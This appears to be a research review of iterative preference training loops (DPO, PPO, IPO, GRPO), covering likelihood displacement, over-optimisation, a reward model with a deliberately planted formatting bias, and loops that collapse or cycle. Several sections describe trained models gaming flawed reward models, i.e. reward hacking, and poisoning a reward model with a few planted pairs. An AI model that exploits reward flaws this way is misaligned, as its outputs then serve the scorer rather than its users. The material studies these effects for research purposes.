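The gains don't always go to the most likely answer. Razin, Malladi and colleagues trained models on one prompt with one-word answers. When they taught OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85 per cent to 1, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. The model's internal representations of "No" and "Never" are similar, so subtracting one from the other removes their shared negative meaning, and what remains can point towards "Yes". Displacement was harmless when Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No". The probability of "Yes" fell from 99 per cent to 3, but it went to variants such as lower-case "yes".

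The same paper reports serious harm in a setting much like one round of a loop. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each unsafe request, and the judge preferred refusals. For over 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO had to lower the probability of one refusal relative to the other. The model's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, even though the training was meant only to teach refusal. Gemma-2B's rate fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent.

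A score measuring the similarity between the model's internal representations of the two answers in a pair predicted which pairs caused displacement. Training only on the 5 per cent of pairs with the least similar representations raised the refusal rate. Adding an imitation term to the loss also prevented the refusal rate from falling, but improved it less.

These results suggest that a loop carries a risk whichever model writes the rejected answers. If the latest model writes both answers, the rejected ones are not very unlikely under it, which should limit squeezing. But Shen and colleagues found that such pairs are unusually alike, which encourages displacement. In the trait experiments by Roe and colleagues, the first model wrote the rejected answers. Those answers probably became less likely under the latest model as it moved away from the first, so squeezing may have grown from round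 to round. This could have contributed to the loss of coherence in some runs, though nobody has tested it.

The chosen answers' probability can fall without training having failed. When the reference model wrote the chosen answers, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over such answers is minus a KL divergence, so this average is zero if the policy hasn't changed and negative if it has. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues use this argument for models that first learned to imitate the chosen answers, and found that quality at first rose as the probabilities fell. The argument applies exactly to continual training in the trait experiments, where the latest model both wrote the chosen answers and served as the reference. The average log-probability of fresh answers from that model had to fall in every round, including those in which the trait grew.

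Later work also suggests that displacement is often harmless and that developers can limit it. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports severe displacement of many chosen answers after one pass of ordinary DPO. A modified loss greatly reduced the displacement, but the resulting models were only slightly better at coding, worse on science and technical subjects, and otherwise about as good. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, attributes squeezing to poorly controlled gradients on rejected answers that the model already finds unlikely, rather than to preference training itself. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes changing the optimiser instead of the loss.

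All these experiments on displacement used one round of training. Some multi-round methods, including AIPO, add a term to keep the chosen answers' probability from falling, but their results don't show how displacement would build up without that term.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In 2024, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found over-optimisation under DPO and two related methods. One of these, IPO, was less affected, probably because its loss targets a fixed margin between the two answers instead of an ever larger one. Larger models were also less affected. The one-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference and began to get worse almost at once.

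Answer length explained part of the drop in quality. The smaller the model, the more closely its implicit reward followed length. But a length penalty did not stop quality from falling in the runs that moved furthest from the reference model, so the models must have been exploiting other features too.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues think the underlying cause is that very different policies can minimise DPO's loss. Suppose the data contain two comparisons between answers A and B, and each answer wins one. A third answer, C, is in no comparison. The reference model gives A and B 49.5 per cent each and C 1 per cent. The loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely, so a policy that gives them 50 per cent each minimises it, but so does one that gives them 0.1 per cent each and C 99.8 per cent. In an experiment with a small network and a single preference pair, DPO and both related methods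 moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data.

A reward model trained on those comparisons would have no more information about C. However, PPO applies its KL penalty to the answers that the policy itself generates. Moving to 99.8 per cent C would produce a KL divergence of about 4.6, which at a beta of 0.1 means a penalty of 0.46 points of reward. PPO would make that move only if the reward model scored C more than 0.46 points higher. This protection weakens as beta falls. At the beta of 0.0001 that Wolf and colleagues used in their RLHF loops, the penalty would be 0.0005 points.

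Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained for only one round. Over several rounds, quality rose and then fell in some of the DPO loops run by Fu and Xue, who deliberately mislabelled some pairs, and by Wang and colleagues, whose model judged its own outputs. Late decline is well documented for repeated DPO, but these loops also had faulty labels and a reference model that changed each round, so the decline may not be due to DPO alone. The over-optimisation curves for DPO and RLHF also have the same shape, so they show that DPO can over-optimise but not that it is worse than RLHF in this respect.

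### Labels that stay fixed during a round

In iterative DPO, the judge labels the pairs before a round begins, and the policy then trains without new feedback until the next round. Suppose the judge prefers longer answers up to 300 words but marks down anything beyond that. The policy's answers start at around 200 words, so the longer answer in each pair usually wins. If training pushes the average to 350 words, the stored pairs still favour longer answers. In PPO, an accurate reward model would give the 350-word answers lower scores and push the policy back towards shorter ones.

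DPO can in principle correct an overshoot. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that DPO raises an answer's probability when the answer wins more often than the current model implies. By the same logic, the probability should fall when the answer wins less often than the model implies. But this correction needs data in which similar answers sometimes win and sometimes lose. A stored pair of long answers has only one label, so DPO treats the answer that won once as a certain winner for the whole round.

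Reinforcement learning avoids training on stale answers, but it still lowers the probability of some answers. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis of squeezing to GRPO, which uses new training answers at every iteration, and finds that training on some tokens can still be harmful.

How much fixed labels matter depends on the length of a round. Rounds in the trait experiments were so short that the labels had little time to go out of date. The runs that lost coherence were among those with the most updates per round, but they also had more training overall. Their labelling rule always preferred the newest answer, so fresh answers would have received the same labels. None of those experiments isolates the effect of fixed labels over several rounds.

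### Why a reward model could be less stable

The constant scoring that corrects mistakes in PPO also makes it more likely to encounter flaws in the reward model. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a phrase that the reward model greatly overrates. A DPO round that samples 2,000 answers has about an 18 per cent chance of including the phrase at least once. A PPO run that samples a million answers would include it about 100 times even if the policy never changed. In practice, each high score makes the phrase more likely, so it appears and is rewarded more often within the same round. DPO could also reinforce the phrase, but only if it appeared in the stored pairs, and new answers containing it would not be scored until the next round.

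*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured overoptimization against a reward model in 2022, before DPO existed. Experience with RLHF shows that the KL penalty often isn't enough to prevent it.

An explicit reward model's advantages can make the problem worse. In the comparison by Razin, Lin and colleagues, explicit models spaced the scores of different answers further apart than implicit rewards did, which helps reinforcement learning make progress. Explicit models trained on chat also did this on maths and code, where they were less accurate than the implicit rewards. Wider spacing speeds up learning from inaccurate scores as much as from accurate ones.

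The evidence over several rounds is also more direct here than for most of DPO's proposed weaknesses. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, PPO loops that continued from an over-optimised policy did not recover in four rounds, even with a newly trained reward model each round. Their very weak KL penalty constrained the policy unusually little, so an RLHF loop with a stronger penalty might do better.

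Under ideal conditions, DPO and a separate reward model are equally stable, because both methods have the same optimum. Preference data that cover more of the possible answers should therefore reduce the weaknesses of both. Broader data would not remove a trait that the judge likes, such as flattery, because both methods learn that preference as part of the reward. A reward model that generalises well across wordings could even strengthen such a trait faster, by rewarding flattery in phrasings that never appeared in the preference data.

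## Which amplifies more when DPO and reward-model training are compared directly?

Neither method amplifies more in every direct comparison. In the closest test so far, repeated DPO and PPO both strengthened a formatting habit far more than a single round of DPO did, and by fairly similar amounts. In studies of models' opinions, DPO sometimes shifted those opinions much more than PPO did, and sometimes the reverse happened, depending on the model's earlier training. None of these experiments matched the two methods on penalty, learning rate and data, so they can't show that the algorithm itself caused the difference.

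### A reward model with a planted bias

Bold text and lists are convenient traits to study because a simple program can detect them. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, introduced a bias towards both into a reward model. They took preference pairs from a public dataset, removed every example with bold text or a list, and added a few pairs in which the two answers had the same words but only the chosen one had the formatting.

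The reward-model test used 200 pairs for each habit, again with answers that differed only in formatting, so an unbiased model would pick the formatted answer half the time. With no planted pairs, the reward model picked the bold answer 57.5 per cent of the time. Adding planted pairs equal to 0.35 per cent of the data raised this to 66 per cent, and 0.7 per cent raised it to 88 per cent. Lists needed even fewer planted pairs, with 0.14 per cent of the data raising the preference from 51 to 71.5 per cent.

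The main comparison used a reward model trained with 0.7 per cent bold pairs and 1.4 per cent list pairs, which picked bold answers 83 per cent of the time and lists 80 per cent. Zhang and colleagues used it to train the same eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three ways:

- **One-shot DPO.** The model wrote five answers to each of 60,000 prompts. The answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a pair, and DPO trained on all the pairs.
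- **Repeated DPO.** The researchers split the same prompts into three sets of 20,000 and ran one round on each. The latest model wrote the answers and served as the reference.
- **PPO.** The policy trained against the reward model's scores, writing new answers as it learned.

The table shows how often each final model used the formatting, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, and its accuracy on the maths test GSM8K.

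| | Bold text (%) | Lists (%) | Win rate (%) | Maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4 | 27.0 | 10.2 | 76.9 |
| One-shot DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 | 79.4 |
| Repeated DPO | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 80.5 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 73.6 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that repeated DPO and PPO both amplify the biases more than one-shot DPO. The difference is large for bold text, but for lists PPO finished only 2.1 points above one-shot DPO. With one answer to each of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, that difference would have a standard error of about 2.5 points from sampling alone. The gap between repeated DPO and PPO on bold text is about two standard errors, and the table does not report variation between training runs.

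### Why fresh answers matter

The first round of repeated DPO, on 20,000 pairs, produced about as much of both habits as one-shot DPO on 60,000, so tripling the number of pairs from the same starting model added little. Two more rounds with fresh answers raised the share of answers containing bold text from roughly 4 per cent to 27 per cent.

The likely reason is that the starting model hardly ever used bold. If its bold answers were spread evenly over the prompts, only about 1.8 per cent of prompts, or some 1,100 of the 60,000 in the one-shot run, would have one among their five answers. Once 4.2 per cent of answers use bold, about 19 per cent of prompts have one, so the reward model can choose a bold answer for nearly 3,900 prompts in a round of 20,000. Lists were common from the start, so many prompts in the first batch already had answers both with and without them.

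In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), repeated DPO with fresh answers also consistently beat one-shot DPO on win rate against the starting model.

### Settings that don't match

DPO used a beta of 0.1, while PPO started with 0.01. In the exact solution, three rounds of DPO at 0.1, each with a new reference model, allow as much movement as one round at 0.033. PPO therefore had the looser penalty, but it amplified both habits slightly less than repeated DPO did.

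Using the same beta for both methods would not have made the comparison fair either. In PPO, beta weighs distance from the starting model against the reward model's score. DPO uses only which answer won, so a narrow win and an overwhelming one count the same. Two runs with the same beta could still end up at very different distances from the starting model.

Repeated DPO also learned more overall, as its win rate shows, and some of its extra formatting may simply reflect that. One rough correction is to divide the increase in each habit by the gain in win rate:

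| | Bold text per point of win rate | Lists per point of win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot DPO | 0.34 | 1.59 |
| Repeated DPO | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 1.07 |

On this measure, repeated DPO and PPO hardly differ on bold text, and one-shot DPO adds the most lists relative to its gain in quality. The correction is crude because the benchmark's judge has similar preferences. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo pairs that differed only in formatting, it chose the bold version 89.5 per cent of the time, counting ties as half.

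The choice of reward model can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Zhang and colleagues also list two models that other teams trained from the same starting model, using reward models trained on more preference data. The one trained with repeated DPO used bold text in 41.5 per cent of its answers and lists in 48.7 per cent. The one trained with PPO used bold text in 7.9 per cent and lists in 57.4 per cent. PPO produced more lists than repeated DPO, the opposite of the result in the planted-bias experiment.

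The reward model with no planted pairs chose lists only 51 per cent of the time, but one-shot DPO on its labels still made lists more common in a version of Llama 3 that already used many of them. This may be because lists appear in answers that score well for other reasons.

Correcting the reward model should therefore help under either algorithm. Deleting every pair that contained formatting removed 57 per cent of the data and made the reward model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues had more success training it to score quality and formatting separately. This cut its preference for bold text from 89 to 50.5 per cent and for lists from 92.5 to 53 per cent, while its accuracy stayed about the same. They used the corrected scores to rank existing models but did not train a policy on those scores, so the effect under repeated training is unknown.

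### Does DPO favour answers outside its data?

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argue that DPO is less reliable than PPO in principle. They prove that any policy PPO could reach by perfectly optimising a reward model fitted to a set of preference pairs also minimises the DPO loss on those pairs, but that PPO cannot reach some other policies that minimise the same loss.

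Their example makes the same point as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, that very different policies can minimise DPO's loss. The reference model splits its probability equally between two answers and never gives a third, and the only pair prefers the first answer to the second. If the policy gives these two answers probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

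which is zero whenever $b$ is zero, even if the policy gives the winning answer 10 per cent of the time and the third answer 90 per cent. PPO could not produce that policy, because its KL penalty for using an answer that the reference never gives would be infinite.

The example is limited evidence about training, because a real language model never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. If it did, DPO training that began from the reference model could not raise that answer's probability. The theorem describes which policies the loss permits but does not establish which of them training will reach.

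A small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible answers provides some evidence that the problem occurs in practice. DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 11 to 23 per cent. The reward model also overrated some unseen answers, but PPO's penalty kept their probabilities low.

### Four rounds of DPO for safety

Xu and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B to put safety ahead of helpfulness. All the runs began from the same model. One-shot DPO used pairs from an existing dataset. In repeated DPO, the latest model wrote the answers and served as the reference, and a reward model labelled the pairs. Models not used in training scored the results. In the table, lower harmfulness scores are better, and helpfulness is measured relative to a published model.

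| | Helpfulness | Harmfulness | Safe answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot DPO | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8 |
| Repeated DPO, round 1 | −3.22 | −5.23 | 86.7 |
| Round 2 | −3.27 | −8.83 | 99.7 |
| Round 3 | −3.26 | −10.21 | 99.9 |
| Round 4 | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9 |
| PPO | 4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6 |

Safety appears to be a trait that the judge favours, and both methods amplified it almost to the limit. The share of safe answers hardly changed after the second round of DPO, but the harmfulness score kept falling, so a developer who tracked only the share would have wrongly concluded that the model had stopped changing.

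Repeated DPO made the model about as safe as PPO did, but PPO finished over seven points ahead in helpfulness. Measuring only safety, the intended trait, would not have shown this difference.

The two methods were closer in general conversation. Human raters preferred PPO's answers in 38 per cent of comparisons and repeated DPO's in 33 per cent, with the rest tied.

### When the judge makes almost no mistakes

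Programming gives a cleaner test, because running the code shows whether it works. Xu and colleagues trained the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on two sets of competition problems. On the introductory problems in APPS, it initially solved 38.6 per cent within five attempts. Repeated DPO lowered this to 34.2 per cent, and PPO raised it to 44.4. On the harder CodeContests, where the model could submit ten programs selected from 1,000, the success rate fell from 15.2 to 3.2 per cent with repeated DPO and rose to 22.4 with PPO. One-shot DPO reduced it to zero and made the model write meaningless fragments of code.

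A biased reward model can't explain these results, since the programs were scored with tests. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) interprets the weak performance of repeated DPO as a sign that DPO has problems beyond stale data, and argues that PPO makes better use of information about individual tokens. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* notes that DPO avoids the noise in PPO's single-answer estimates by comparing two answers directly, but that no theorem guarantees that a lower DPO loss brings a higher expected reward.

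However, PPO's lead depended on its implementation. The basic version solved only 18 per cent of the introductory problems, far fewer than repeated DPO. Three changes improved it:

| PPO version | Introductory problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Basic | 18.0 |
| With normalised advantages (how much better an answer did than expected) | 38.1 |
| With larger batches as well | 42.3 |
| With a gradually moving reference model as well | 44.4 |

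PPO also trained for 16 passes over the problems, and the researchers kept the version that did best on a validation set. DPO trained for one pass because its performance had deteriorated. When the model found no correct solution to an APPS problem, repeated DPO used one from the dataset as the chosen answer, so some of the training data did not come from the model.

The moving reference affects traits as well as quality. It gradually relaxes the penalty on changes the model has already made, much as repeated DPO does when it resets the reference each round. A PPO run with a moving reference can therefore accumulate a judge's bias even though it has no separate rounds.

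### Opinions after one round of each method

The two studies of opinions show how easily the ranking can change. Both ran each method for only one stage, with no repeated rounds.

Bhatia and colleagues used their artificial pairs of supporting and opposing answers to train models with DPO and PPO. For PPO, they first trained a reward model on these pairs. They also tried SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. The table shows the average change in the preferred stance across eleven topics, in percentage points, calculated from their results for each topic.

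| Earlier training data | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, mostly neutral | Support | 0 | 42 | 17 |
| WildChat, mostly neutral | Oppose | 5 | 49 | 1 |
| Alpaca, mostly supportive | Support | 5 | 11 | 2 |
| Alpaca, mostly supportive | Oppose | 36 | 27 | 2 |

The WildChat rows are for Llama-3-3B, and Qwen3-4B showed a similar contrast between PPO and DPO. In the last row, PPO moved the model further than DPO on eight of the eleven topics. This reversal needs confirmation, because the paper prints identical changes for its Llama and Qwen models in the Alpaca runs. One set is probably a misprint.

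Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect in the WildChat runs to its KL penalty, and found that weakening it allowed more movement. But DPO's learning rate was 20 times PPO's, which could account for much of the difference. SimPO used the same pairs as DPO but PPO's learning rate, and its effect was also much smaller than DPO's.

DPO's lead may also come from the source of the answers. PPO can reinforce only what the policy writes, and the models trained on WildChat often declined to give an opinion. DPO trained on answers from a much larger model, which took a clear stance on every topic. If this explains the lead, it should shrink or disappear when the model being trained writes both answers in each pair, as it does in most self-training loops.

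Training on UltraFeedback, an ordinary preference dataset, gave a different pattern again. PPO increased the WildChat-trained Llama model's support for climate action by 20 points, and DPO by only one. Support for abortion rose by five points with PPO and seven with DPO.

In their study of political and other group opinions, Liu and colleagues also compared how much DPO and GRPO amplify an imbalance in the training data. They used survey questions that two demographic groups usually answered differently, and varied the share of training examples that matched one group's view. They counted amplification when a model's answers favoured the majority view more strongly than its training data did, for example when 60 per cent of the data matched one group's view but 80 per cent of the model's answers did.

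Every training sequence amplified the majority view on questions covered in training. Sequences ending in DPO amplified it more than those ending in GRPO, even with the same learning rate and no KL penalty on GRPO. Amplification was weakest when GRPO followed DPO and remained strong when DPO followed GRPO. When models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed much closer to the mix of views in the data.

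Training each method to its exact optimum would not produce this ranking. If a model starts evenly split between two answers and 60 per cent of the data favour one, DPO's optimum at the study's beta of 0.1 gives that answer 98 per cent of the time. Without a penalty, GRPO's optimum gives it every time, because the more popular answer always has the higher expected reward.

The zero-spread problem probably stops GRPO well short of that optimum. GRPO sampled eight answers to each question. If the model gives one answer 90 per cent of the time, all eight answers are the same on 43 per cent of prompts, and the model learns nothing from those prompts. At 98 per cent, this happens on 85 per cent of prompts.

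GRPO is only a partial stand-in for reward-model training here because its reward came from a rule. The rule picked one group's answer at random, in proportion to each group's share of the mix, and rewarded answers that matched it. The amplification score also uses only each model's most likely answer, and Liu and colleagues note that the methods might rank differently if it used all the answer probabilities.

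A method that amplifies a model's leanings only a little in one round could still pass them on effectively when the model's outputs become training data. In another experiment, the researchers chose teacher models with similar leanings and trained smaller models on their answers to unrelated tasks, such as maths problems. The smaller models picked up the teachers' leanings most strongly when the teachers' last training stage was GRPO straight after supervised fine-tuning, and least strongly when it was DPO at the same point.

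### A matched comparison

We found no study that follows the same implanted trait through several rounds of both DPO and reward-model training. Zhang et al. and Xu et al. come closest, but they compared several rounds of DPO with a single PPO run and did not retrain the reward model between rounds.

A fair test would give every method the same seed model and the same outside judge. The table lists four versions of the loop, each differing from the one above it in one respect.

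| Version | Source of the training signal | New answers | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with direct labels | The outside judge | Once a round | DPO |
| DPO with a reward model | A reward model trained on the judge's labels | Once a round | DPO |
| Online DPO | The same kind of reward model | Every step | DPO |
| PPO | The same kind of reward model | Every step | PPO |

Comparing the top two rows would show what the reward model's errors add, comparing the middle two would show the effect of fresh answers, and comparing the bottom two would isolate the effect of the update. The DPO versions with a reward model should draw the winner of each pair at random, with the probability implied by the difference in scores. DPO would then receive some information about the size of each difference, as PPO does.

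Each version should retrain its reward model, if it has one, on the same number of new labels every round. The policies will come to write different answers, so the experiment also needs a control in which all four versions use the same prompts and labelled pairs each round. That control would show how much of any gap comes from the data each policy creates for itself.

A fairer comparison of DPO and reward-model training would end each round when the policy reaches a fixed KL divergence from that round's starting model, since matching beta or the learning rate is not enough. Researchers could then compare how much of the trait each method adds at the same divergence. They would also need to report runs that never reach that divergence, since discarding them could hide a method's failures.

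The trait should begin in about 20 per cent of answers, which leaves room for both growth and decay. With one answer to each of 500 test prompts, the standard error would be about 1.8 percentage points. A separate judge should measure the trait, and other tests should track quality and variety. Each version also needs several training seeds, because a large test set does not measure variation between runs.

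The outside judge's preference should vary too. It could pick the answer with the trait 60 per cent of the time in one set of loops, 50 per cent in another and 40 per cent in a third. If the trait grew under the 50 per cent judge, the cause would have to be the training process or a link between the trait and something else the judge favours. With four versions, three judges and five seeds, the basic experiment needs 60 loops of perhaps six rounds each.

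Those loops should continue from the latest model and use it as the reference. A smaller follow-up could separately vary which model each round starts from and which model it penalises distance from, using either the first or the latest model for each. This would show whether restarting protects against amplification equally well under DPO and PPO, and whether the protection comes from resetting the weights or from keeping the reference fixed.

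The same design could also test Roe and colleagues' rule that the newest model's answer always wins. Measuring both the implanted trait and side effects, such as shorter sentences, in every round would show which PPO amplifies and whether DPO amplifies the same one.

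## Does the loop settle, cycle or collapse if it runs indefinitely?

In theory, a loop that takes the latest model as its reference every round collapses onto the answers the judge ranks highest, provided the judge ranks answers consistently. If the judge's preferences are circular, so that it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the loop can cycle indefinitely. A loop tied to a fixed reference model or a fixed dataset can settle and keep some variety in its answers. These are mathematical results about idealised loops, which run for far more rounds than most experiments.

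### A loop with two settings

In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues study a loop in which a developer chooses how closely the reference model follows the current policy and how much of the data the policy writes. They mainly analyse identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO whose optimum has a simple formula. IPO doesn't assume that the judge's choices come from a hidden reward. It trains the policy to beat a supply of other answers as often as possible, minus the usual penalty:

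$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[P(y\succ y')\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \text{with the solution} \qquad \pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,w_\mu(y)/\beta}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution that supplies the answers for comparison, $P(y\succ y')$ is the probability that the judge prefers $y$ to $y'$, and $w_\mu(y)$ is the average win rate of $y$ against answers drawn from $\mu$. The win rate replaces the reward used in RLHF and DPO. IPO's training loss pushes the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers toward a fixed margin of $1/(2\beta)$. The paper's $\beta$ is the inverse of the $\beta$ used here.

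The loop then repeats

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_0(y)^{1-\alpha}\,e^{\,w_t(y)/\beta}, \qquad \mu_t = \lambda\,\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\,\mu_0,$$

where $\pi_0$ is the first model, $\mu_0$ is a fixed source of answers, and $w_t$ is the win rate against answers drawn from $\mu_t$. If $\alpha$ is 0, the reference never moves, and if it is 1, the reference is always the latest model. If $\lambda$ is 1, the latest model writes every answer.

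DPO's loop has the same form but uses its own fitted scores instead of the win rates. Chen, He and colleagues prove that DPO's exact optimum does not depend on the source of the answers if and only if the judge fits the Bradley–Terry model.

### Collapse when the judge has a ranking

The collapse result applies to judges whose preferences are strongly transitive, including every Bradley–Terry judge. Strong transitivity means, for example, that a judge that prefers A to B 60 per cent of the time and B to C 70 per cent of the time prefers A to C at least 70 per cent of the time.

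When $\alpha$ is 1, the top-ranked answer's probability approaches 100 per cent and the entropy approaches zero. This is the limit of the compounding that occurs with a fixed reward and a moving reference. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the loop stops short of complete collapse, and setting $\pi_{t+1}$ equal to $\pi_t$ shows where it stops. The log-odds between two answers $y$ and $y'$ settle at

$$\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_0(y')} \;+\; \frac{w(y)-w(y')}{\beta\,(1-\alpha)}.$$

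Moving the reference nine-tenths of the way to the latest model therefore has the same long-run effect as dividing beta by ten. In the interview example, the first model gives the lucky answer 10 per cent of the time, and the judge prefers it in 60 per cent of comparisons. The table shows where the lucky answer's probability settles when beta is 0.1.

| How far the reference follows the latest model ($\alpha$) | IPO | DPO |
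|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 86.5% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 99.7% |
| 0.9 | 99.96% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 | Approaches 100% | Approaches 100% |

DPO moves the policy further than IPO at the same beta because it converts a 60 per cent preference to log-odds of 0.41, while IPO uses its margin of 0.1 over an even win rate. For preferences close to even, DPO's value is about four times IPO's.

Chen, He and colleagues conclude that a more varied first model can't fundamentally prevent concentration, because any fixed influence fades over the rounds. The formula only partly supports this. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the first model's log-odds never fade, but the second term can grow large enough to outweigh them. The researchers also cite a larger share of answers from the latest model as a cause of collapse, but with only two answers that share has no effect, because the difference in win rates is 0.1 whichever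 model wrote the comparisons.

When a judge's preferences aren't strongly transitive, a developer can mistake a temporary leader for the eventual winner for many rounds. Suppose the judge's preferences are fixed, with A beating both B and C 55 per cent of the time and B beating C 95 per cent of the time. The first model gives C 80 per cent of the time and A and B 10 per cent each. Under IPO, with beta at 0.1 and both settings at 1, B rises to 84 per cent after one round and 96 per cent after two, because C is common at first and B nearly always beats it. Once C has almost gone, only the comparison between A and B matters, and A slowly gains. A overtakes B in the ninth round, and its share eventually approaches 100 per cent.

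### Cycling when preferences run in a circle

Some judges' preferences form a cycle instead of a ranking. Suppose one user of an assistant likes brief answers best, then warm ones, then detailed ones. A second prefers warm, then detailed, then brief, and a third prefers detailed, then brief, then warm. Each user is consistent, but a two-to-one majority prefers brief to warm, warm to detailed, and detailed to brief. A single judge can produce the same cycle by attending to a different quality in each comparison. No hidden reward can represent these preferences, since it would have to score each answer higher than itself.

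To see what this does to a loop, suppose that each of the three preferences holds 80 per cent of the time. The latest model writes all the answers and serves as the reference, and beta is 0.1. The first model slightly favours brief answers. Exact IPO updates then give these probabilities:

| Round | Brief | Warm | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% | 39% |
| 2 | 21% | 20% | 60% |
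| 3 | 5% | 49% | 47% |
| 4 | 3% | 91% | 7% |
| 5 | 25% | 75% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 86% | 14% | 0.03% |
| 7 | 99% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Brief answers lead at first, so the other answers are mostly compared with brief ones, and detailed answers win most of those comparisons. Once detailed answers lead, warm ones have the advantage, and once warm answers lead, brief ones do. By the tenth round, detailed answers are back at 94 per cent. A developer would think the judge favoured warm answers if they stopped after round 4, or brief answers if they stopped after round 7.

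An even split is a resting point, since every answer then wins half its comparisons, but here the slightest imbalance grows. For three answers that each beat the next with probability $\tfrac12 + a$, and with an even first model and fixed source, Chen, He and colleagues prove that the loop moves away from the even split and keeps oscillating if

$$\text{IPO:}\quad \alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1, \qquad\qquad \text{DPO:}\quad \alpha^2 + \frac{16\,a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1.$$

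If the reference is always the latest model and that model writes at least some of the answers, both conditions hold at every beta. A larger beta makes the swings build up more slowly but doesn't stop them. The 16 in DPO's condition is the square of the factor of four between the two methods, so DPO can start to cycle at betas four times as large.

They also prove that the IPO loop settles on a single policy from any starting point, whatever the preferences, if

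$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda S}{2\beta} < 1,$$

where $S$ is the largest singular value of the table of preferences after subtracting one half from every entry. It is a measure of how strong the preferences are overall. In the example, $a$ is 0.3 and $S$ is 0.52. If the reference follows the latest model halfway and that model still writes all the answers, IPO oscillates at betas below 0.2 and certainly settles at betas above 0.52. Neither theorem decides what happens in between. DPO oscillates at betas below 0.8.

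The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of answers grows, because $S$ can be as large as $(K-1)/2$ with $K$ answers. For 1,000 answers, a beta of 0.1 and a fixed reference, a developer who knew nothing else about the preferences could let the latest model write only 0.04 per cent of the data and stay within the guarantee. DPO's guarantee is stricter. With three answers, a fixed reference and half the data from a fixed, uniform source, it requires a beta above 72, while common values are around 0.1. Neither guarantee gives usable settings, but both show that it helps to have a larger beta, more data from a fixed source and a reference closer to the first model.

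### Simulations with human ratings

Chen, He and colleagues tested the theory on preferences derived from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rated 35,331 answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four answers to each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair of answers, they picked one of the five qualities at random and turned the difference in scores on that quality into a probability that one answer beats the other. This produced 4,924 strongly transitive sets of preferences and 118 cyclic ones, and they left out the rest.

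They then applied the IPO formula to each set for 3,000 rounds, with half of the answers coming from the latest policy. The policy was a set of four probabilities that changed from round to round, not a language model. On the transitive sets, the final entropy fell to nearly zero as the reference followed the policy more closely or beta shrank. On the cyclic sets, the same changes made the swings larger on average, though their size varied a lot between sets. With alpha at 0.45, one cyclic example settled when beta was 1.25 but kept oscillating when beta was 0.0625. The patterns persisted when the team estimated each preference from only five simulated comparisons.

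Only 1.6 per cent of the sets of four answers were cyclic, even though switching randomly between qualities makes cycles more likely. If that is typical, collapse is a more common danger than cycling. But a prompt can have thousands of plausible answers, which give many more chances for a cycle than four do.

### How much fixed data keeps a loop stable?

A developer can also anchor a loop by mixing fixed reference data into every round. Ferbach and colleagues studied loops with and without such data, in which each model imitates a judge's picks from $K$ answers. Without reference data, only the top-rated answers eventually remain. When $K$ is very large, $t$ rounds of this loop have exactly the effect of RLHF with a beta of $1/t$. A small $K$ slows the process, because no answer's probability can grow more than $K$-fold in a round. With reference data, they proved that the average of $e^r$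 stays above its starting value, but they did not prove that the loop settles.

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) supplies part of the missing proof and allows for judges whose tastes vary. It also shows that, without reference data, an arbitrarily small change in reward can completely change the limit, provided that some answers have rewards only just below the highest. For example, if plain answers have a reward of 1.00 and lucky ones 0.99, the loop ends with only plain answers, but raising the second reward to 1.01 makes it end with only lucky ones.

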